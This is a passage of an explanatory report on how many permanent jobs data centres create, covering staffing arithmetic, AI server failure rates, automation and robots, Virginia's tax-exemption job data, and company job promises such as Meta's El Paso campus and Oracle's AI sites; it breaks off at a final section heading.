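# Permanent jobs at data centres: how many there are, what they pay and what skills they need

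## What a data centre is and how its jobs are counted

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that store and process data for people elsewhere. Websites, email, card payments, video streaming and artificial intelligence (AI) all depend on them. Companies need many workers to build a large data centre but few to run it, which makes jobs a contentious subject where they want to build. A town may give up land and tax revenue, and its residents want to know how many of them will still have work there in ten years.

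Meta, the company that owns Facebook, broke ground on such a site in El Paso, Texas, in October 2025, according to its *Breaking Ground on Our New AI-Optimized Data Center in El Paso* (2025). In a March 2026 update, Meta put the investment at more than $10 billion, with more than 4,000 construction jobs at the peak and more than 300 operating jobs once the site is complete. That is about thirteen peak construction jobs for each operating job. The figure of 300 is a forecast, since the site will not come online until 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026). It also doesn't specify who will employ these workers.

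### Inside the building

The computers are servers, machines without screens or keyboards that sit in tall metal racks. Switches and fibre-optic cables link them to one another and to the outside world. Everything else is there to keep them running. Electricity comes in on high-voltage lines, often through a substation on the site, and nearly every data centre has diesel generators in case the grid fails. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, so the building needs industrial cooling. The site also has fences, access controls and guards.

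The industry measures a data centre's size by the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW, or millions of watts), because two buildings with the same floor area can hold very different machines. Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the world, and the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) interviewed more than 150 companies, officials, residents and experts for its report *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). According to the report, a small data centre needs 5 to 20 MW and a larger one 100 MW or more, while a Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 MW. At that rate, the 1,000 MW (one gigawatt) planned for El Paso would supply a million people.

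These power figures cover the computers, the cooling and the rest of the building. A company that quotes only the power of its computers will report a lower figure for the same site, which makes the number of jobs per megawatt higher.

### Types of site

An enterprise data centre belongs to one company, typically a bank or an insurer, which runs it for its own use, often in an office building or on a corporate campus. This type is in decline as companies move their computing to the cloud, where they rent machines from technology firms.

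In a colocation data centre, the owner rents out space, power, cooling and security, and the tenants bring their own computers. One building may have twenty or more tenants. Tenants send their own staff to look after their machines, so the people working there have many employers, and the owner's payroll includes only some of them.

A hyperscale data centre is a very large site that serves one of the big technology companies, chiefly Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The company may own or lease the site, and in a leased building either the landlord or the tenant may run the power and cooling. In July 2026, Meta and the investment manager BlackRock formed a venture to develop and operate the El Paso campus, according to Reuters' *Meta, BlackRock partner on $14 billion El Paso data center* (2026). Some of the 300 workers there may therefore end up employed by a company other than Meta itself.

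AI has increased the power that hyperscale sites need and changed how they are cooled. Training an AI model takes large clusters of specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw more power than ordinary servers and sit closer together. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026) report in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* that most older data centres in the United States draw 1 to 2 MW or less, whereas new requests for a grid connection generally exceed 100 MW and can approach a gigawatt. Dense racks give off more heat than air can easily carry away, so operators pipe liquid close to the processors. In El Paso, Meta plans a closed loop that recirculates the same water, in buildings that can house both ordinary servers and AI hardware.

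The other change is the campus, several data centres side by side under one owner. The largest campuses are much bigger than older sites. Axios' *Meta confirms expansion of $50B data center* (2026) reports that the utility Entergy will need ten new power plants with a capacity of about 7,500 MW for Meta's campus in Louisiana. By comparison, the city of New Orleans drew about 1,200 MW on a peak summer day. Training AI models does not require a fast connection to users, so a company can build an AI campus far from any big city. JLARC saw this as an opportunity for remote and poorer counties, where 300 jobs would also matter more.

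### The life of a site

A single data centre building usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. Crews clear and level the land and put up a steel frame and concrete walls, then electricians, pipefitters and cooling specialists take over. Industry representatives told JLARC that about 1,500 workers are on site at the busiest point. This figure is the peak construction workforce. It gives little indication of how long each worker stays, since the people who level the ground may leave before the cable crews arrive.

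Installation and testing overlap with the end of building. Technicians mount and connect the servers, and engineers run the generators and cooling under load to find faults before any customer depends on the equipment. The site then goes into operation and the operating staff take over. Operating staff are all the people who work there regularly, whoever employs them. A permanent job is a continuing job in running or maintaining the site, as opposed to one that ends with the building work. A security guard's post is still permanent even if the security firm loses its contract and the guard loses the job.

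On a campus, construction and operation overlap. Full build-out can take five years or more, so the first building may have its operating staff while builders are still pouring concrete for the third. A headcount of everyone on site in such a year includes both groups, and the construction jobs will end when the last building opens.

Operators typically replace their computers about every five years, and they often alter the power and cooling to suit the new machines. Equipment and software made up 68 per cent of what data centre companies invested in Virginia between 2021 and 2023, against 20 per cent for buildings and site works. But most of the equipment money goes to manufacturers outside the state, and workers who come for a few weeks to replace servers do not hold permanent jobs at the site, even if crews return regularly.

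### What a jobs figure includes

Published figures for the same site can differ several times over, partly because some include contract workers, who work on site but for another firm, such as a security or maintenance company. Company representatives told JLARC that contract workers make up about half the operating staff of a typical data centre. JLARC estimated that data centres in Virginia accounted for more than 8,000 full-time jobs in the 2023 fiscal year, counting both employees and contract workers. The economists who modelled the industry for JLARC started from the job numbers that companies report to the state, halved them to remove contract workers, made some smaller adjustments, and arrived at an average of 4,373 direct jobs for 2021 to 2023.

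Economic studies sort jobs into direct jobs, which are at the site; indirect jobs, which are at its suppliers; and induced jobs, which exist because both groups of workers spend their wages in shops, restaurants and so on. Economists estimate induced jobs with a model rather than counting them. The Virginia study counts a contractor's job as indirect, even if the contractor is an electrician who works inside a data centre every day. A reader who takes "direct" to mean "on site" in that study will undercount the people in the building by about half.

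Job counts also differ because of when they are taken and how long the jobs last. Meta's figure of 4,000 builders is for the busiest point of construction. In a letter to El Paso's city council on 9 June, Meta (2026) reported that over 2,300 construction workers were on site at that date. To compare short jobs with long ones, economists use the job-year, which is one person employed full time for one year. An electrician who spends six months on the site accounts for half a job-year, and a technician who stays for a decade accounts for ten. JLARC's total of 59,000 jobs a year from data centre construction in Virginia, which includes supplier and induced jobs, reflects one year's building, and those jobs would end if companies stopped building.

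Announcements can also be premature or describe only part of a project. Meta first said in October 2025 that its El Paso data centre would employ 1,800 builders at the peak and about 100 people in permanent jobs. Five hours after publication, it added a note that both numbers were for an initial phase only. Meta has since raised the permanent figure to "more than 300" for the same site, but *What does El Paso Get from Meta?* (Tricarico, 2026) gave it as "up to 300" in September 2026. At that point the city was still waiting for Meta to confirm that local people would have priority in hiring.

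What Meta has signed is a good deal smaller. In the City of El Paso's *Tax Abatement Agreement* of December 2023, a Meta subsidiary undertook to provide 50 full-time jobs, in total, for all phases of the site. The details are worth a look, because they show how much room a definition can leave:

- The jobs fall due four years after the completion deadline, which is itself seven years after the first foundations go in. For El Paso that means about 2036 or later.
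- Each job must pay at least the median hourly wage of the El Paso area, with a floor of $16.43.
- Remote employees count if they live in the county or within 50 miles of the site.
- The company must "provide or cause to be provided" the jobs, and the reporting form has a column for the name of the employer, which suggests that contract workers count too.

The agreement also specifies that nothing in it requires the company to reach 50 jobs. If the company falls short, the city may cut that year's 80 per cent tax reduction by eight percentage points for each missing job, which would leave no reduction at 40 jobs. Meta told the council in its June letter that its commitments, including those on jobs, "are not aspirational" and rest on binding agreements. That is more or less true of 50 of the jobs, but the other 250 have only been announced.

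The last cause is that some counts include jobs away from the site, which companies may describe as jobs they "support". In the same letter, Meta mentioned over 200 jobs that its supplier Faith Technologies will support in El Paso, making components for this data centre and other customers. These may be good jobs, but they are not at the data centre. For the Louisiana campus, Axios reported 1,000 direct and 1,900 indirect jobs, which together come to nearly three times the number of jobs there will be on site. The broadest of these counts is Amazon's. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) quotes an Amazon executive's figure of more than 270,000 jobs "supported" across the US economy in one year by the company's data centre investments, including jobs for builders and technicians and at equipment makers and local businesses.

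### One site, four totals

Suppose a company builds a data centre in a town. Construction takes two years, with 1,000 workers at the peak and 600 on average. Once the site is running, 40 people work there for the company and another 40 for contractors. An economist estimates that suppliers and local spending account for a further 120 jobs elsewhere in the region.

| "Jobs" | What the number includes |
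| --- | --- |
| 40 | The company's own employees at the site |
| 80 | All operating staff, contract workers included |
| 200 | Operating staff plus indirect and induced jobs elsewhere |
| 1,080 | Builders at the peak plus all operating staff |

All of these figures are correct, but a critic of the project will quote the 40 and its promoter the 1,080. Skinner found that development proposals often combine temporary construction jobs with permanent ones, as in the 1,080. The figure of 80 is the right one for a resident who wants to know how many people will work at the site in ten years.

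Comparing 80 permanent jobs with 1,000 temporary ones is misleading because it ignores how long the jobs last. Two years of construction with an average of 600 workers comes to 1,200 job-years. The 80 operating staff add 80 job-years a year, so they match that total after fifteen years if the site stays open and keeps needing 80 people.

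## What determines how many people a site needs

How many operating staff a site needs depends mainly on how many positions the operator wants filled at every hour of the year and how much equipment breaks or wears out. A bigger building holds more equipment but needs few extra people on the night shift, so a site with twice the megawatts usually needs less than twice the staff.

### Cover at every hour

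A post that must be staffed day and night takes about 4.9 people. A year has 8,760 hours. A 40-hour week comes to 2,080 hours a year, but holidays, sickness and training cut the time an employee spends on the job to about 1,800.

Shift length has little effect on how many people a site needs, because the number of hours to cover stays the same. Longer shifts do mean fewer handovers. According to the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, shifts of 8 to 10 hours were the most common in every major region in 2023, and 17 per cent of respondents reported shifts of more than 10 hours.

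An actual rota gives the same result. *Revealing the myth of single person continuous shift coverage*, an article in Mission Critical Magazine, uses ten engineers to keep two on site at all times: six who work five eight-hour shifts a week, three who work four ten-hour shifts, and one who covers holidays, sickness and training. A manager, a supervisor, two coordinators and an assistant bring the team to fifteen, which the article gives as the minimum for one critical building of any size. An operator who can accept occasional interruptions can staff weekdays only, with five to seven people and a manager. Covering nights and weekends therefore roughly doubles the team that looks after power and cooling, not counting guards or server technicians.

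### Repairs and replacements

The staff needed for repairs comes from a different sum:

staff = machines × repairs per machine per year × hours per repair ÷ hours per worker per year

A 100 MW building might hold 8,000 AI servers, each with eight GPUs and drawing about 12 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. If each server needs 0.65 repairs a year and each repair takes three hours of labour, the work comes to 15,600 hours a year, enough for about nine full-time technicians. The repair rate comes from Meta's failure data, discussed below. The three hours is an assumption and the least certain figure in the estimate, because published repair times usually measure how long a machine is out of service. A server can be offline for days of tests but need only an hour of a technician's time.

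The same formula works for replacing servers. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), Uptime's yearly survey of data centre owners and operators, found that servers stay in use for about 41 months on average, down from 44 in 2023. At that rate, about 2,300 of the building's servers would need replacing each year. At four hours each, that is enough work for five people, though visiting crews may do it instead of permanent staff.

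*Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations* (Van Loo, 2015) describes how Uptime calculates the number of staff a site needs. The operator adds up a year's hours for each trade, including shift cover, planned maintenance, repairs, help for visiting suppliers and requests from tenants, then divides by the hours one person can work in a year. The result is usually not a whole number, so the operator can round it up or cover the remainder with a contractor or overtime, preferably keeping overtime below 10 per cent. Walking the rounds and answering alarms do not fill a shift, so the person on duty can also do maintenance, and the site needs fewer people than if the operator staffed the two kinds of work separately.

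### From one building to a campus

The table below is an illustration. The single building has five round-the-clock posts: two facilities technicians, one server technician and two guards. The campuses have several such buildings on one site.

| | One building, 100 MW | Four buildings, 400 MW | Ten buildings, 1,000 MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round-the-clock posts | 5 | 12 | 24 |
| People to fill those posts | 24 | 58 | 117 |
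| Server technicians on days | 9 | 35 | 87 |
| Electrical, cooling and controls staff on days | 6 | 18 | 40 |
| Managers and office staff | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Stores, deliveries and cleaning | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| Total | 49 | 135 | 290 |
| Staff per 100 MW | 49 | 34 | 29 |

Power rises tenfold from the first column to the last, but staff only about sixfold. One fence and one gatehouse can serve the whole campus, so ten buildings need seven guards on duty instead of twenty. Facilities technicians can cover neighbouring buildings, and one manager can run several teams. Server repairs, however, increase in proportion to the number of servers. This is also why staff per 100 MW falls by 15 between one building and four, but only by another 5 between four and ten.

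These totals are close to real figures, such as Virginia's average of about 50 workers per building and the "more than 300" Meta has announced for its 1,000 MW site in El Paso. This is only weak confirmation, because the inputs are guesses and slightly different guesses would change the totals by a third. The pattern across the columns is more reliable than any one number, though it would weaken if the buildings were miles apart or if each had a different customer that required its own guards and technicians.

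### When cover is too thin

For sites at the upper two of the four levels on its resilience scale, Uptime recommends at least one or two qualified operators in the building at all hours. That alone means five to ten employees. Van Loo describes three data centres that got their cover wrong:

- One had two or three people on every shift, which is a lot by the standards Uptime sees. But only two people on the entire staff were qualified to run the equipment, so when someone found a fault on the rounds, they had to call for help and wait.
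- Another had very good technicians and too few of them. Overtime ran far above 10 per cent, and the staff showed signs of fatigue.
- The last had no one on rounds at all. Guards watched the alarms and phoned technicians, and the operator relied on backup equipment to carry the load until they arrived.

If one of the five people who fill a round-the-clock post leaves, the other four must each work about 2,190 hours a year to cover it, which is 22 per cent above normal. In Uptime Institute's *Operators struggle to retain staff* (2024), 69 per cent of operators reported that employees had left in the past year. A site that hires exactly 4.9 people per post will therefore be short-handed for part of most years, and some operators hire a few more people than this calculation requires.

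The link between thin staffing and outages is less clear. In the survey behind Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026), 92 per cent of operators thought human error had contributed at least a little to their serious outages over three years. When asked how, 59 per cent chose staff failing to follow procedures, and only about a quarter chose too few staff. A procedural error during maintenance, for example, led to the cooling failure at a CyrusOne data centre in late 2025 that stopped trading on the CME exchange's systems for 11 hours.

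Uptime's older assessments also make a better case for training than for bigger teams. Van Loo reports that 7 per cent of the sites Uptime assessed had too few people, while twice as many had people without the right qualifications. Uptime sells assessments and training, so it has an interest in operators worrying about staff. Good staff do prevent failures, though. In Uptime's database of incidents and near misses, maintenance and technicians who spotted trouble early accounted for 42 per cent of the outages that operators avoided, compared with 38 per cent for backup equipment.

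### Hyperscale and colocation

Colocation operators employ more than ten times as many people per square foot as hyperscale companies, according to *Not All Data Centers Are Created Equal* (2026) by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Part of the reason is that colocation sites have customers in the building, and staff have to sell them space, escort their visitors and carry out their work orders. Sales and customer support make up 11 per cent of employees at colocation companies and 0.8 per cent at hyperscale companies. Almost 60 per cent of the hyperscale workforce are engineers, who can run many sites from a head office.

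Jobs per square foot is a misleading measure for a town choosing between two projects, because sites differ so much in size. Revelio puts a typical colocation campus at around 100,000 square feet and the largest hyperscale campuses at more than 2.5 million, roughly 25 times the area. With a tenth of the staff per square foot, a hyperscale campus of that size would still employ about two and a half times as many people.

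The percentages also describe whole companies. Most of a hyperscale company's software engineers never work in a data centre, so their share of the payroll is a poor guide to who works at a given site. If the count per square foot includes some of those engineers, the real gap between the two types is even wider than ten to one.

A more basic problem with the figures is that they imply implausibly large workforces. Revelio extrapolates from them to between 700,000 and 2.5 million on-site jobs at the 700 or so data centres under construction in the United States. That is 1,000 to 3,500 people per data centre, many times what the arithmetic above or Meta's own forecast for a gigawatt campus would support. The staff per square foot, the floor area or both must be wrong. A building with many tenants plausibly needs more staff, since it creates more work, but the estimated size of the gap is too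 unreliable for planning.

### What AI hardware adds

AI servers fail often. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs suffered 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Hardware caused 78 per cent of them, or about 0.65 per server per year. At 100,000 GPUs, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is nearly three times the smaller job's rate per server.

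Failure rates at other clusters are in a similar range. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in IBM's AI clusters, with the supplier needed to repair many of the failures. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes how engineers cut the daily failure rate on a cluster of thousands of GPUs from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent by targeting recurring faults. The next table applies each rate to the 8,000-server building, again assuming three hours of labour per repair. It treats every rate as a share of servers and, for the 100,000-GPU estimate, assumes the same 78 per cent share of hardware faults.

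| Measured rate | Repairs per server per year | Technicians for 8,000 servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM clusters, 2–5% a month (*ReviveMoE*) | 0.24–0.60 | 3–8 |
| 0.1% a day, after fixes (*BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*) | 0.37 | 5 |
| Meta job on 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 0.65 | 9 |
| Meta estimate for 100,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 1.8 | 24 |
| 2% a day, before fixes (*BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*) | 7.3 | 97 |

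A headcount taken in a cluster's first months will overstate the permanent staff, because a new cluster can need ten or twenty times as much repair work as a settled one.

The number of technician visits could be higher or lower than the table implies. It could be lower because some interruptions do not need a visit. Some of Meta's hardware faults turned out to be firmware bugs, and restarting the servers cleared most of the operating system faults. In a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, 46 per cent of maintenance tickets concerned software, 41 per cent hardware and 13 per cent the building or its environment, according to *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026). The number could be higher because Meta's figures leave out failed parts that do not stop a training job, and because some repairs take several attempts.

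Newer chips may raise the failure rate. The memory on Nvidia's H100 GPU produces errors about three times as often as the older A100's, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and memory was the largest cause of interruptions in Meta's job. Cables add fewer faults. The same paper gives a failure rate at Alibaba of 0.057 per cent a month for the links between servers and their nearest switches. With one link per GPU, the 8,000-server building would lose about 36 links a month, compared with more than 400 server faults.

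An AI building does not necessarily need more repair staff than an ordinary one of the same power. Although AI servers break far more often, there are far fewer of them per megawatt. The same 100 MW could run 160,000 ordinary servers that each draw a twentieth as much as an AI server. If only 3 per cent of those needed a repair in a year, the two buildings would have the same number of repairs.

There is little evidence on how liquid cooling affects staffing. Donnellan and colleagues write that large AI facilities require more staff for major new projects, and new skills to handle the heat, but they say this to explain why hiring has become harder, and they do not count cooling staff. High-density racks are still unusual, with about one in seven operators reporting any above 50 kilowatts. Liquid cooling adds pumps, filters and coolant to maintain, and a technician may have to disconnect hoses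 before removing a part. If that lengthened the average repair from three hours to four, the example building would need about three more technicians. Cooling failures seem rare so far, causing 2 of 678 interruptions in Meta's job.

Oracle claims a much larger effect. Pitcock (2026) writes in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* that the company's AI sites typically have more than a thousand workers once operations begin and grow, and that it expects to hire nearly 8,000 people across four states. Pitcock is an Oracle executive, and these are mostly promises about unfinished sites. Even with the failure rate Meta estimates for 100,000 GPUs, the gigawatt campus above would need around 450 people. A site of that size would reach a thousand only if repairs took much longer than three hours, many staff did work other than running the building, or the count included people still installing equipment.

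### What automation takes away

Software already does much of the work of finding and fixing faults. A failed server usually goes through automated tests and repairs, and a person looks at it only if those do not work, according to *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a paper on a simulator that two Meta engineers helped to build. Google has now partly automated the diagnosis of the remaining faults too. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that uses test results to identify which of a machine's more than 100 replaceable parts is faulty, then tells a technician what to reseat or swap.

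Google compared this system with its previous hand-written rules on live repairs. Average downtime fell by 18 per cent for GPU machines and 16 per cent for machines with Google's own AI chips. On the GPU machines, the share of cases the software diagnosed rose from 83 to 94 per cent, leaving expert technicians about a third as many to diagnose by hand. The effect on other staff is less clear, because downtime includes hours of automated testing, and a technician still has to walk to the rack and change the part.

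An operator can also decide not to fix a broken machine. Pattabiraman and colleagues describe clusters that keep spare servers running to take over from failed ones, and that permanently retire servers that fail repeatedly. A retired server needs no technician until someone removes it. This makes more sense for cheap servers than for AI servers, which tie up a lot of money when idle, so AI sites have a stronger reason to keep repair crews.

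Robots could take over some of the physical work, and Meta is testing them. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's reporting, lists machines from Watney Robotics, Kinova and ABB that swap network cables, restart servers, reseat hardware and cut power. Meta already uses simpler "tugger" robots to move heavy racks in Iowa and Virginia, according to Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres*, while its inventory robots reportedly struggle to get around corners. The technology site tbreak notes that Meta has given no timetable for wider use.

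Cabling is hard for robots because the racks are dense and a clumsy arm can disturb a working connection. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) describes cable work in data centres as still mostly manual. The same team's earlier cable-handling system worked under controlled conditions but was brittle and hard to scale.

One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable robot could take over as much as 80 per cent of some technicians' workload, according to Techstrong.it. Meta has not endorsed the number and says its expansion requires more skilled employees. If the estimate were right and applied to every daytime server technician on the gigawatt campus, about 70 of the 290 jobs would go. Most of the others would remain, because the need for guards, electricians and night staff does not depend on how many cables a robot can swap.

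Leaving the building empty at night would make a bigger difference, since each round-the-clock post removed cuts nearly five jobs. Remote monitoring makes this possible in principle, because someone in another city can watch the alarms for many sites. Van Loo objected in 2015 that a single fault often sets off others before anyone can drive in, and operators today remain cautious about handing control to software. In the 2026 survey, 71 per cent of respondents would trust a well-trained AI system to analyse sensor data or rank alarms, 31 per cent would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits, and 16 per cent would let it change the configuration of power and cooling equipment.

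## How many people operating data centres employ

Virginia keeps the best records of how many people work in data centres. Since 2010, it has exempted data centre companies and their tenants from sales tax on servers, cooling equipment, generators and similar items. In return, companies in the scheme must report their jobs, wages and investment every year, and the state publishes the totals.

According to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), operators reported 9,395 jobs in fiscal 2025, up from 7,955 the year before. Over fiscal 2024 and 2025 together they added 2,807 jobs and invested $80.6 billion, or about $29 million for each new job. Neither the tax department nor the state's economic development agency checked the companies' figures. Operators ended 2024 with 7,955 jobs but listed only 7,785 existing jobs in 2025,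 because some had cut staff and others had reported in one year but not the other. The net gain over the two years is therefore closer to 2,640.

The figure of $29 million per job overstates the investment needed to create one. About 68 per cent of the money went on tax-exempt equipment, some of which replaced old servers in buildings that already had their staff. Excluding equipment, operators spent $25.7 billion, or $9 million per new job. Companies also pay for a building a year or two before anyone works in it. If the $37 billion that operators invested in fiscal 2022 and 2023 produced the jobs of the following two years, each job took about $13 million.

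The exemption saved operators $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025. That is about $207,000 for each of the 9,395 jobs, compared with an average salary of nearly $120,000 for the new ones. The jobs alone would not justify the exemption, but the state expects to come out ahead because it estimates that taxes on the buildings, equipment and wages will bring in more than the exemption costs.

### Whether Virginia's figure includes contract workers

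The totals are published without a definition of a job, and the evidence conflicts on whether they include contract workers. Jason El Koubi, who heads the state's economic development agency, describes the 9,395 as "total direct employment by these companies", which suggests that the figure excludes contract workers. But JLARC's economists halved the numbers in earlier filings to remove contract workers.

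JLARC's reading is more likely to be right because its staff had interviewed the companies. If so, the number of people who work at the sites is close to 9,395. If El Koubi's wording is literal and contract workers are half the staff, the number would be nearly 19,000. Either way, the filings leave out about a tenth of the industry, which doesn't claim the exemption.

Company representatives told JLARC that a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, about half of them on contract. That is one worker per 5,000 square feet. JLARC notes that some distribution centres have one per 650 square feet, which would mean about 385 workers in a building of the same size, nearly eight times as many.

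The figure of 50 is an estimate from interviews, and the warehouse figure covers only some distribution centres, so the typical gap may be smaller. Local officials in Virginia told JLARC that they saw the small workforce as an advantage, because industries with more employees put more pressure on roads and schools.

### Named campuses

Companies announce jobs for each project, so their figures can be used to compare sites, unlike Virginia's totals. The table below gives the figures for eight projects, with a dash where the announcement or article has no number. Most of the figures come from announcements that Skinner collected. Meta's numbers for Nebraska accompany Bahar and Wright's article *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, the numbers for its Louisiana campus are from Axios, and the numbers for Abilene are from Pitcock, the Oracle executive.

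| Campus | Power | Investment | Construction workers | Permanent jobs | Investment per permanent job | Promised or filled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, Sarpy County, Nebraska | – | $2.5bn+ | 1,300+ at peak | 300+ | $8m | Filled |
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | 1,000 MW | $10bn+ | 4,000+ at peak | 300+ | $33m | Promised |
| Meta, Louisiana | – | $50bn | – | 1,000 | $50m | Promised |
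| Amazon, north-west Louisiana, three campuses | – | $18bn | 2,250 | 750 | $24m | Promised |
| Amazon, Mississippi, all sites | – | $25bn | – | 2,000 | $13m | Promised |
| Microsoft, Pecos, Texas | 2,000 MW | – | 6,000+ at peak | "hundreds" | – | Promised |
| Google, Jackson County, Alabama | – | $1.5bn, for an expansion | 1,000+ | "hundreds" | – | Filled, before the expansion |
| Oracle, Abilene, Texas | – | – | 8,000+ to date | – | – | Open, but no count |

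Only the Nebraska row has a number for existing jobs, and it comes from Meta. The Alabama site has run since 2019, but Google says only that it employs "hundreds" there. The construction column also mixes different measures. Oracle's 8,000 is everyone who has worked on the Abilene site since 2024, so the peak workforce there must have been lower. Amazon's 2,250 may or may not be a peak.

Meta gives the same staffing figure, "more than 300", for Nebraska and El Paso, although El Paso will cost four times as much. This is partly because staff numbers rise more slowly than the size of a site. Prices have also changed since Meta broke ground in Nebraska in 2017, and the two campuses may hold different equipment.

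The dollar figures may not cover the same things, either. El Paso's $10 billion comes to $10 million per megawatt. If AI servers filled the whole gigawatt, there would be about 80,000 of them, and the $10 billion would come to $125,000 per server even if none of it went on buildings. An AI server with eight GPUs costs well over that, so the investment figure almost certainly leaves out most of the computers. Virginia's $80.6 billion includes them. Jobs per dollar is therefore a bad way to compare announcements with each other, or with the Virginia average, unless the companies specify what they are counting.

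### Jobs per megawatt

Jobs per megawatt is a better ratio, but few announcements include both numbers. El Paso's ratio is 30 permanent jobs per 100 MW. Microsoft's "hundreds of long-term operational roles" at Pecos could mean 200 to 900 jobs, or 10 to 45 per 100 MW. For Meta's Louisiana campus, the utility plans about 7,500 MW of new power plants. If the campus used all of that capacity, the ratio would be 13 jobs per 100 MW, but utilities build spare capacity, so the true ratio is probably higher. If the campus used half, the ratio would be 27, close to El Paso's.

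The best evidence for small data centres is JLARC's typical building, which has 50 workers. JLARC does not say how much power the building draws. If it draws between 50 and 100 MW, it would have 50 to 100 workers per 100 MW, two to three times as many as El Paso.

The ratio seems to fall between a single building and a gigawatt campus, which matches the staffing arithmetic in the previous section. It shows no clear further fall above a gigawatt. All the figures for the big campuses are promises, and companies have a reason to round them up, which would hide some of the decline.

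Larger data centres can employ more people in total even if they employ fewer per megawatt. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told Skinner that the data centres now under construction in the United States provide many more jobs than those of years ago because they are so much larger. A town that gets a 1,000 MW campus will probably see more permanent jobs than a town that gets a 50 MW building, but it will also give up far more land and power for each job.

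### Oracle's thousand jobs per site

Oracle's promise of more than a thousand workers at a typical AI site is far higher than the others. Pitcock names five sites in the four states where the company expects to hire nearly 8,000 people, or about 1,600 per site. That is five times what Meta promises for 1,000 MW in El Paso, and more than six times the average of 250 at Amazon's three Louisiana campuses. At El Paso's ratio of jobs to power, each Oracle site would need more than 5,000 MW.

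Oracle's permanent jobs are high per site, but not relative to the number of construction workers. The construction figures for its five sites add up to roughly 24,000 workers, or three for every permanent job. Amazon's ratio in Louisiana is also three to one, and Meta's in Nebraska is a little over four to one. This comparison is weaker evidence, though, because Oracle's construction figure for Abilene is a running total.

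Pitcock's wording may explain some of the gap. The thousand workers are there "as operations begin, grow, and evolve", when crews are still installing and testing equipment in the later buildings. The number of operating staff at Abilene could settle the matter, because that site, part of the OpenAI-led AI data centre programme Stargate, is already running. Pitcock gives the number of people who have helped to build Abilene but not the number who operate it. Until Oracle publishes the operating figure, a council considering an Oracle proposal should plan for a few hundred operating jobs per gigawatt and not count on more.

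### Checking promises against delivery

A promise of jobs is easy to make because hardly anyone outside the company can check it. Meta can satisfy its agreement with El Paso by providing 50 jobs, and is not obliged to provide even those. Virginia's scheme is stricter. To qualify, a company has to sign a memorandum of understanding with the state, create at least 50 jobs that pay one and a half times the local average wage, and invest at least $150 million. In poorer areas, the minimum is 10 jobs and $75 million.

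These minimums are low for a modern campus. Fifty jobs for $150 million is one job per $3 million, and operators in Virginia invested nearly ten times as much for each job they added. A company that announced 500 jobs and created 60 would keep its exemption unless its own agreement set a higher target.

State law allows Virginia to publish only combined figures that could not identify a business, so the public cannot tell from the reports whether a particular company created the jobs it promised. Operators filed 62 reports for fiscal 2025, with an average of about 150 jobs per report, or three times the minimum. But some operators run many buildings, and some companies could have fallen short even though the average is well above the minimum.

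The state also has only four years of data in the current form. Before 2022, it collected data from companies only in the first years of their agreements, so it did not know how many people older sites still employed. Some companies missed the deadline in earlier years, but all of them reported for 2024 and 2025.

The result of a check also depends on its timing. Staff arrive as each building on a campus opens, so a count after two years would make an honest promise look broken, while a count in the busiest year of installation would overstate the number of permanent jobs. The fairest test is to count operating staff a year or so after the last building opens, with contract workers listed separately. The closest example in the table is Meta's Nebraska campus, eight or nine years after it broke ground, and its figure of 300 is plausible for a large hyperscale site.

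### A figure from Brazil

Estimates from outside the United States can be much higher. *Data Centers: The Error of Generalizing Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts* by Santos Filho (2026) cites a July 2026 study by FGV Projetos, the consulting arm of a Brazilian university foundation. The study estimates that a 100 MW AI data centre in Brazil would sustain about 1,860 permanent jobs, after creating 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and installation.

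That is 62 times El Paso's ratio of jobs to power. Lower wages might lead a Brazilian operator to hire more guards, cleaners and technicians than an American one, but not sixty times as many. The 1,860 figure comes from an input–output model, which estimates how spending in one industry supports work in others, so most of those jobs are probably elsewhere in the economy. Scala Data Centers, which builds and runs data centres, and Norgás, a gas company, commissioned the study.

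Santos Filho advises readers to interpret the result in light of that method. The paper's main argument is that evidence from one country should not settle questions about another, because local conditions differ. This would count against applying Virginia's ratios to Brazil. The objection is weaker for staffing than for water or electricity, because a data centre in São Paulo has the same kinds of servers as one in Virginia and also needs cover every hour of the year. Differences in labour law, wages and the number of tenants could still double the staff, but that would not explain most of the gap.

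Santos Filho also argues against judging a data centre only by its on-site staff, since engineers can run its systems from other cities and many other businesses depend on its computing. That may be a good reason for a country to want data centres, but it is less persuasive for the town that hosts one, because the bank or software company that uses the computing could be a thousand miles away.

### Why national totals mislead

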